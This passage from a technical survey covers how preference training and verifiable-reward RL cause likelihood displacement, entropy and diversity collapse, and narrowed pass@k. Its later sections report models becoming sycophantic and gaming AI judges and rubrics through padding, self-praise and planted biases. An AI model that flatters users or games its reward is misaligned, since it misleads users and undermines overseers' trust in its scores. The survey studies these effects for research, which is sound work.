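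The probability of correct answers began to fall before the reward did, which made it an earlier warning sign. It stayed flat at first while rewards rose. In the run the researchers examined most closely, it then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while rewards kept rising and gradients stayed stable. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward began to fall. The researchers describe a "death spiral" in which penalties on wrong answers have a larger effect as answers become less likely, which makes correct answers less likely still. When they applied a single update to models from steps 120 to 140, the probability of correct answers fell for more than half the questions.

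Searching makes this worse in two ways. First, GRPO penalised good queries when the final answer was wrong. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct answer's search. Second, the retrieved text differs from what the model would write itself, and each extra round of searching lowered the probability of what the model wrote next.

The remedy, LLDS, penalises any drop in log-probability relative to the previous policy, but only on answers with an advantage of zero or more, and only when the whole action (such as a query) has become less likely. Like DPO-Positive, it does not penalise increases. A weak penalty delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a penalty 20 times stronger prevented it for the 500 steps shown. These results support the proposed cause, although the penalty also restrains the policy more generally,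 which might help by itself.

The 7-billion-parameter base model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% with GRPO to 48.0% with LLDS. The GRPO figure came from an earlier project's best checkpoint before collapse. That project scored 43.1% with PPO, which is more stable in this setting, so much of the improvement restores performance that developers lost when they replaced PPO. The paper cites both Razin and the May study and presents the collapse as a new consequence of a known fault.

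### When a fall in likelihood does harm

A preferred answer is one wording among many. If training shifts its probability to equally good wordings, the model's answers don't get worse. Razin and colleagues suggest that this often happens in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a modest fall in the likelihood of preferred answers can accompany improvement. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and compared the answers with those of other companies' models on 433 prompts. The best results often came when the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers were both middling, rather than when the first was as high as possible and the second as low as possible. Slightly lower likelihood went with more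 varied output and better scores. Adding a supervised term had little effect unless it changed the likelihood of the preferred answers, and raising that likelihood too far could lower performance. A reward model judged the answers, so the scores are a proxy for human preference.

Higher likelihood did help with factual recall, as models that assigned more probability to preferred answers scored better on two sets of trivia-style questions. The number of acceptable answers probably explains much of the difference between tasks. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. A mathematics problem has few, which *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects with several reports that DPO tends to weaken mathematical reasoning. When a model becomes less likely to refuse an unsafe request, the lost probability may move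 to a harmful answer.

Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the fall has gone too far. The first is that entropy over the ten most likely next tokens rises and then falls. It rises as tokens from the preferred answers lose their lead and the probabilities even out, then falls as other tokens overtake them and start to dominate. With DPO and IPO, this turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. The second sign is that the ten most likely tokens hold a shrinking share of the total probability, which happened with the hinge loss while entropy kept rising. Output then becomes more random, and the model may switch languages in the middle of an answer. A developer can track both signs during training without collecting new human judgments.

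### Divergences that resist displacement

DPO-Positive and its relatives add a term to the loss. In February 2026, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, went back to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. KL belongs to a family of measures

$$D_f(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

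with $f(t) = t \log t$. Repeating DPO's derivation with another $f$ gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)\Big]$$

For KL, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$, and the ones cancel to give ordinary DPO. Under mild conditions, the derivation works whenever $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

Pipano and colleagues proved that the same loss also follows from a defective objective whose penalty covers only the answers recorded in the data. Under that objective, moving probability to an unrecorded answer incurs no penalty. If some unrecorded answer has at least as high a reward as the recorded ones, the best policy keeps the ratio $t$ for every recorded answer at or below the value where $f$ is smallest. For KL that value is $1/e$, or about 0.37. In the example with three answers, this would limit A and B to a probability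 of at most 0.11 each. To resist displacement, $f$ must therefore have its minimum at $t = 1$ or higher.

SquaredPO uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$. Its derivative is $(\log t)/t$, so the loss reacts more strongly as an answer becomes less likely. If A stays at 0.30, lowering B to 0.12 gives the same loss that DPO reaches only when B falls to 0.03. If A drops to 0.10, the drop subtracts 3.3 from the margin, compared with 1.1 in DPO.

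The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four passes over the data. They included χPO, a method based on the chi-squared divergence. The table gives win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

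Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, though by less than under DPO, and the researchers note that their condition on $f$ is necessary but may not be sufficient. SquaredPO prevented the later decline in quality, but it never beat the untrained model by more than about one point, and DPO did at least as well when training stopped after one pass.

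## Loss of variety in a model's answers

After preference training, a model asked the same question several times tends to give much the same answer each time. Some of this narrowing is intended, since an arithmetic problem has one right answer. But the loss of variety is harmful in story writing and in searches for prompts that make another model misbehave. It is also harmful when developers sample many answers and keep the best, because repeated attempts only help if they differ.

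The usual measure of variety is entropy. For a single position in an answer, *EDIS* (2026) gives the standard definition, a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. Its exponential, $e^H$, gives the effective number of options. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 0.69, so the effective number of options is $e^{0.69}$, or about 2. If their probabilities are 98% and 2%, the entropy is about 0.10, and the effective number of options is about 1.1.

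Entropy describes the variety among a model's answers to one prompt. A model can also lose variety across prompts, for example by writing every story and every summary in the same style.

### How a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2

Suppose people ask for a drink recommendation, and 60% prefer the answer "tea" while 40% prefer "coffee". In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for tea is then $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the reward for coffee. A policy that only maximises reward will recommend tea every time, however small the majority, because recommending coffee lowers its average reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a split of 51 to 49.

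A KL penalty prevents this extreme, but it seldom reproduces the 60/40 split. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the best policy recommends tea when $p = 0.6$.

| Reference model (tea/coffee) | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
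|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 90/10 | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10/90 | 14% | 20% | 87% |

The policy matches people's preferences only when the reference model is evenly split and $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy favour the majority choice more than people do, and the policy also inherits any imbalance in the reference model. If the reference model favours tea by 90 to 10, no value of $\beta$ can bring the policy back to 60/40, because the reward can only increase tea's share.

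In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy practically ignores the minority. The bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and replacing the KL divergence with a related measure does not remove it. The bias also seems common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspected that differences in answer length were partly responsible.

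In their guide, Raheja and Pochhi credit the finding to Xiao but describe preference collapse as the result of leaving out KL regularisation. Readers could conclude that the KL penalty prevents collapse, although Xiao mainly argues that the penalty's reference model is one cause of it.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the table applies to it as well. IPO's bounded target preserves more variety, with an optimum of 73/27 where DPO's is 98/2. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that using other divergences in DPO or PPO also increases variety but somewhat reduces alignment.

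Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, whose average is the policy's entropy. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which reproduces the 60/40 split exactly. In practice, a Llama model trained this way sometimes repeated one word over and over. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. At $\beta = 1$, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that matched preferences best produced answers averaging 256 tokens, compared with 131 for standard RLHF, and their entropy was no higher.

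### Measurements after RLHF

The first broad measurement came from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 had already found less variety after RLHF in particular settings, using a simple measure of word overlap. Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, mainly on summaries of Reddit posts by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. From each model they took 16 answers to each of 500 posts. If $O_i$ is the set of answers to post $i$, and $D$ is any score for the diversity of a set of texts, the two kinds of variety are

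$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\big(\{\text{first answer in each } O_i\}\big)$$

They used three versions of $D$: the number of distinct word sequences, how far apart the texts are in meaning based on another model's representations, and how often the texts contradict one another.

On the first two scores, RLHF's answers to a single prompt varied much less than those from supervised fine-tuning, and its answers across different prompts varied slightly less. The contradiction score showed no meaningful difference within or across prompts. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF, yet on the first two scores its answers across prompts varied at least as much as those from supervised fine-tuning. The reward model alone therefore can't explain the loss across prompts, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to it. The trends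 were the same in five sizes of OPT, an older family of models.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety when models followed general instructions. They suspected that their scores had missed a difference, because the scores suit texts of about a sentence, and noted that RLHF's longer answers can distort such comparisons. So this study's clear evidence of lost variety comes from short summaries.

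Models trained with RLHF scored higher than supervised ones on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage grew on instructions with several steps. Kirk and colleagues concluded that developers trade variety for generalisation, but could not tell how much of the trade-off is unavoidable.

In the researchers' test, a stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of answers to the same prompt, even though it should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. They did not explain this result, and recommended borrowing from older reinforcement learning, where several methods deliberately add diversity.

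Variety in finished answers is also distinct from variety in next-token predictions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both at each step of training and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently. Kirk's scores measure variety in finished answers, while most later work on RLVR tracks token entropy, so similar trends in the two literatures may be different effects.

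### Entropy collapse under verifiable rewards

In RLVR, entropy can fall almost to zero early in training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. After 800 steps, little of either remained. One formula with two fitted constants described the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and average token entropy $H$ in each run:

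$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Accuracy rises in proportion to the fall in $e^H$, the effective number of options. Since $e^H$ cannot drop below 1, accuracy cannot exceed $b - a$. A model that starts with an entropy of 0.5 has an $e^H$ of 1.65, so training can add at most $0.65a$ to its accuracy. Cui and colleagues could estimate this ceiling from the early part of a run. They also noted that the relationship resembles Gao's 2022 formulas for overoptimisation, which predict reward from KL divergence.

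The fit doesn't prove that lost entropy limits accuracy, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit a simple curve. It also describes only runs in which nobody intervenes. When the researchers held entropy at various levels, they found no relationship between those levels and performance.

Their account of the mechanism is on firmer ground, since the predicted changes in entropy matched the measured ones. From one step to the next, roughly,

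$$\Delta H \propto -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t),\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage. Take a position with two options at 90% and 10%, and an entropy of 0.33. Rewarding the likely token might move them to 95% and 5%, which lowers the entropy to 0.20. Rewarding the rare token might move them to 80% and 20%, which raises it to 0.50. A model's likely tokens are more often the good ones, so the covariance stayed mostly positive and entropy kept falling.

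A few tokens cause most of the loss of variety. In the first step of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average covariance was 0.003, but among the top 0.02% of tokens it was 5.65. The researchers proposed two fixes that affect only these high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises any change in their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for both fixes and for an earlier one from DAPO, which lets the probability of rewarded tokens rise further in each round.

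| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with DAPO's higher limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is a side effect of both RLHF and RLVR. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that RLHF models have low entropy and may lose the good calibration of pretrained models. In RLVR, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that miscalibration was worse when entropy collapsed more severely.

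### Entropy bonuses, an older remedy

Falling entropy was a familiar problem long before language models. An agent that settles on one action too early never discovers better ones, so reinforcement learning researchers have added an entropy bonus to the objective since the 1990s:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi_\theta)$$

Many standard algorithms include an entropy bonus, as does the original PPO paper. When Cui and colleagues tested the bonus, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little influence on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over other baselines. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. According to Cui and colleagues, most recent RLVR projects leave out both terms for these reasons.

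*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) keeps the entropy term but changes its form. It adds the term to each token's advantage, limits its size, and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Training then gives more weight to tokens the model is uncertain about, without directly pushing the model towards random output. The motive was the observation that words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes another project that put an ordinary entropy term back into the RLVR objective. These researchers knew about the standard remedy, but it needed reworking before it helped.

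### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

A model that loses variety may stop finding solutions it used to find occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. The following example has two problems and invented success rates.

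| Model | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds on a single attempt nine times as often as the base model, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly have solved within 128 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1%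 to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave nearly the same result. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

After DeepSeek-R1, many researchers expected RLVR to let models discover new strategies, as reinforcement learning had done in Atari games and Go. One objection to the pass@$k$ evidence against this view is that a base model may reach a right answer by luck when it has hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, since a guess will rarely pass every unit test.

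Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is less secure. Part of the evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two competition problems. They also left open whether a model trained for much longer could beat the base model at large $k$. Raising the number of answers per prompt during training from 8 to 32 helped a little, which suggests that training choices matter. A high pass@128 is also of little practical use to someone who can't check which of the 128 answers is right.

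Lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@$k$ improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's. They also tried a small KL penalty, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The KL result resembles Kirk's odd result from 2023, although the two experiments used different algorithms, rewards and measures of variety.

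Yue and colleagues credit two earlier reports of the pass@$k$ pattern, one of them in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. They do not cite Kirk. Some later papers, including *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), do connect the pattern to Kirk's work.

### Collapse in self-distillation

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RLVR, could extend the range of problems a model solves, because a stronger teacher supplies new patterns of reasoning. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the same model that receives extra information, not a stronger model.

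In *Learning from the Self-future*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this to LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens in any order instead of from left to right. The student first writes a complete answer. At each step, the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, then sees a quarter of the still-hidden tokens from that answer, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.0% to 81.0%, compared with 79.8% for a version of GRPO that needed 18 times as many training steps.

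In some settings, accuracy peaked and then collapsed. Luo and colleagues say this resembles what happens in RLVR, and they cite the 2025 study of collapsing search agents. Limiting how much any single token could contribute to the loss made most runs stable. Without that limit, one run began to collapse around step 150, and by step 500 its accuracy was 69.4%, lower than before training.

They suspect the model's output became too narrow, because the loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher. Suppose a teacher gives two good answers 50% each. A student that gives only the first has a divergence of 0.69 in this direction. The divergence from teacher to student is infinite, because the student never gives the second answer. Both measures reach zero only when student and teacher agree exactly, so the direction matters when the student can't match the teacher or training stops short. Ordinary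 on-policy distillation and the RLHF objective penalise divergence in the same direction.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the evidence for the collapse is a fall in accuracy, which can have other causes. Using the divergence from teacher to student instead would discourage narrowing, but it reached only 77.9% accuracy in Luo and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K.

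## Flattery and other ways of pleasing the judge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief or praising weak work. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it. A common explanation is that human raters like agreement and that training exaggerates this preference. Developers have since replaced many of the raters with AI judges and written rubrics, but models have learned to tailor their answers to these too.

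### How a judge's bias becomes a training target

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before reinforcement learning, the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Raters who compare one answer of each kind choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. Training then turns this mild preference into habitual agreement in three steps.

1. The Bradley-Terry model converts the raters' choices into a reward lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ for agreeing answers.
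2. The KL-regularised objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41/\beta}$.
3. The share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 27% at $\beta = 1$, to 36% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 94% at $\beta = 0.1$.

The same arithmetic turns a 60/40 preference for tea into 98/2, but here the majority's choice is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$,

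$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than corrections. With a large $\beta$, the group with the higher average reward also has the higher average $e^{r/\beta}$. With a small $\beta$, a few very high scores can determine which group's average is higher. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually persuasive, score 1. If agreeing answers start at 20% of all answers, their share falls to 19% at $\beta = 1$ but rises to 95% at $\beta = 0.1$.

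Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without earning a higher average reward, because the reward depends on log-odds. If they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds are still slightly negative, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average.

### What human raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

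To see whether raters had rewarded this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful answers. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice:

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \phi_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

Here $\phi_i$ indicates which answer has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that raters give it. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

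In a second test, Sharma and colleagues wrote short corrections to 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed each misconception. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used an earlier preference model to pick each endorsement from 4,096 candidates. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

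Optimising against a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards what the user liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But using the same preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute.

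The covariance formula helps explain such mixed results, since the same reward model can score agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

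Agreement is often the right response, which complicates the evidence from preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred answer in three public datasets was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, and separated the results by whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

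| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's data, the source of the 2023 comparisons, shows a much stronger preference for agreement with valid factual claims than with invalid ones. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, and Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries, shows almost no preference for agreement. These results weaken the claim that human feedback in general teaches flattery, but a model trained mostly on valid claims may still learn that agreement earns reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not test this because they examined the labels without training models on them.

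Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda A(y)$ from the reward when the user's belief is false, with

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A = 1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A = 0\big]}\right)$$

In the 60/40 example, the penalty equals 0.41, which exactly cancels the lead. They prove that the penalty keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level with the smallest possible change to the RLHF solution, as measured by KL divergence, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty requires a detector for agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

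### AI judges

The same steps apply to RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort the training objective.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Human evaluators judged the results, so the comparison does not rely on an AI judge rating models trained on its own labels.

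| Training | Preferred to supervised model, summaries | Preferred to supervised model, helpful dialogue | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | – | 64% |
| RLHF | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| RLAIF | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The only statistically significant difference between RLHF and RLAIF was in harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

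The AI judges were also biased by position. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest judge usually favoured the first summary, while the smallest almost always favoured the second. Averaging the judgments from both orders largely removes this error, because the order is unrelated to the summaries' content.

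Length is harder to separate from quality. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after RLHF and 164 after RLAIF, so AI labels lengthened them about as much as human labels did. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates for summaries of equal length, RLHF's fell from 73% to 61% and RLAIF's from 71% to 59%. More than half of each method's lead over 50% was therefore due to length. Because humans judged these comparisons, the win rates don't show how strongly the AI judge itself favoured length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies, which found that AI judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own quality.

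A judge might also favour text from its own model, but Lee's experiments cannot reveal this. In one of them, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained version's dialogue 66% of the time. Every answer the judge scored came from a version of that model, so a general bias toward its own text would have raised all the scores together.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that models overtrained against an AI judge answered most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", a kind of flattery. The paper also traces the evasiveness of earlier assistants to human raters, who had been choosing the more harmless answer and so favoured refusals to engage, which are always harmless. In both cases the model gave the judge more of what the instructions favoured.

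The wording of those instructions can encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for social values without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, once with criteria that emphasised each of 20 values and once with criteria that emphasised its opposite. In all 20 pairs, emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite. The averages were 39.9% for the values, 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge, and the gap within pairs was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values moved it in both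 directions.

### When a rubric prefers the worse answer

A rubric written for a single prompt gives a judge less room than a general value does to score by vague liking. But the judge may still misapply an item, or the rubric may omit something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one; the verifier is the model that checks answers against the rubric during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers independently. At each checkpoint, they took the rubric items that the verifier had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

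With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied. The proportions were similar, but the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes overall.

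The panel then compared the final medical model from the strong-verifier run with the original model before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Misapplied rubric items cannot easily explain this reversal, because the same three models made both comparisons. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

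Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of unwanted content. During training, the share of presence items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence items it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

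A list of this kind rewards padding because an extra sentence can gain credit but rarely loses any. Suppose a sentence has a 10% chance of satisfying an item worth a tenth of the weight, and no item penalises irrelevance. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.01, and so does adding another like it, so the best strategy is to keep writing. GRPO can magnify a small gain. If seven answers score 0.60 and a padded one scores 0.61, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and gives the padded answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1.00.

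The trained models' answers did become much longer and contain more false claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain with a different balance of rubrics. They also ran each setting only once. They cite Gao's work on overoptimisation, but not Singhal's or Park's earlier work on longer answers under RLHF and DPO.

### Planting a bias in the judge

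Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias instead. One judge gave a normal score, a second looked for a chosen feature, and the training reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each feature on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following data and the fixed format in the medical data, perhaps because the model rarely produced these by chance.

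Models began exploiting a bias sooner when the feature accompanied good answers more often early in training. In the instruction-following data, the particular words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model began exploiting them at about step 116. Self-praise was much less common in good answers, and the model began exploiting it only at about step 478. A bias toward a feature that accompanies quality, as length often does, is therefore likely to do harm sooner.

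Self-praise did the most damage. On a strict instruction-following benchmark, the model trained with this bias scored 23.7%, compared with 31.7% before training and 33.3% after training without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge, it scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without the bias. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the damaged model. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so these runs are better evidence that a bias can cause these effects than of how often natural biases do.

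### Rubric dropout

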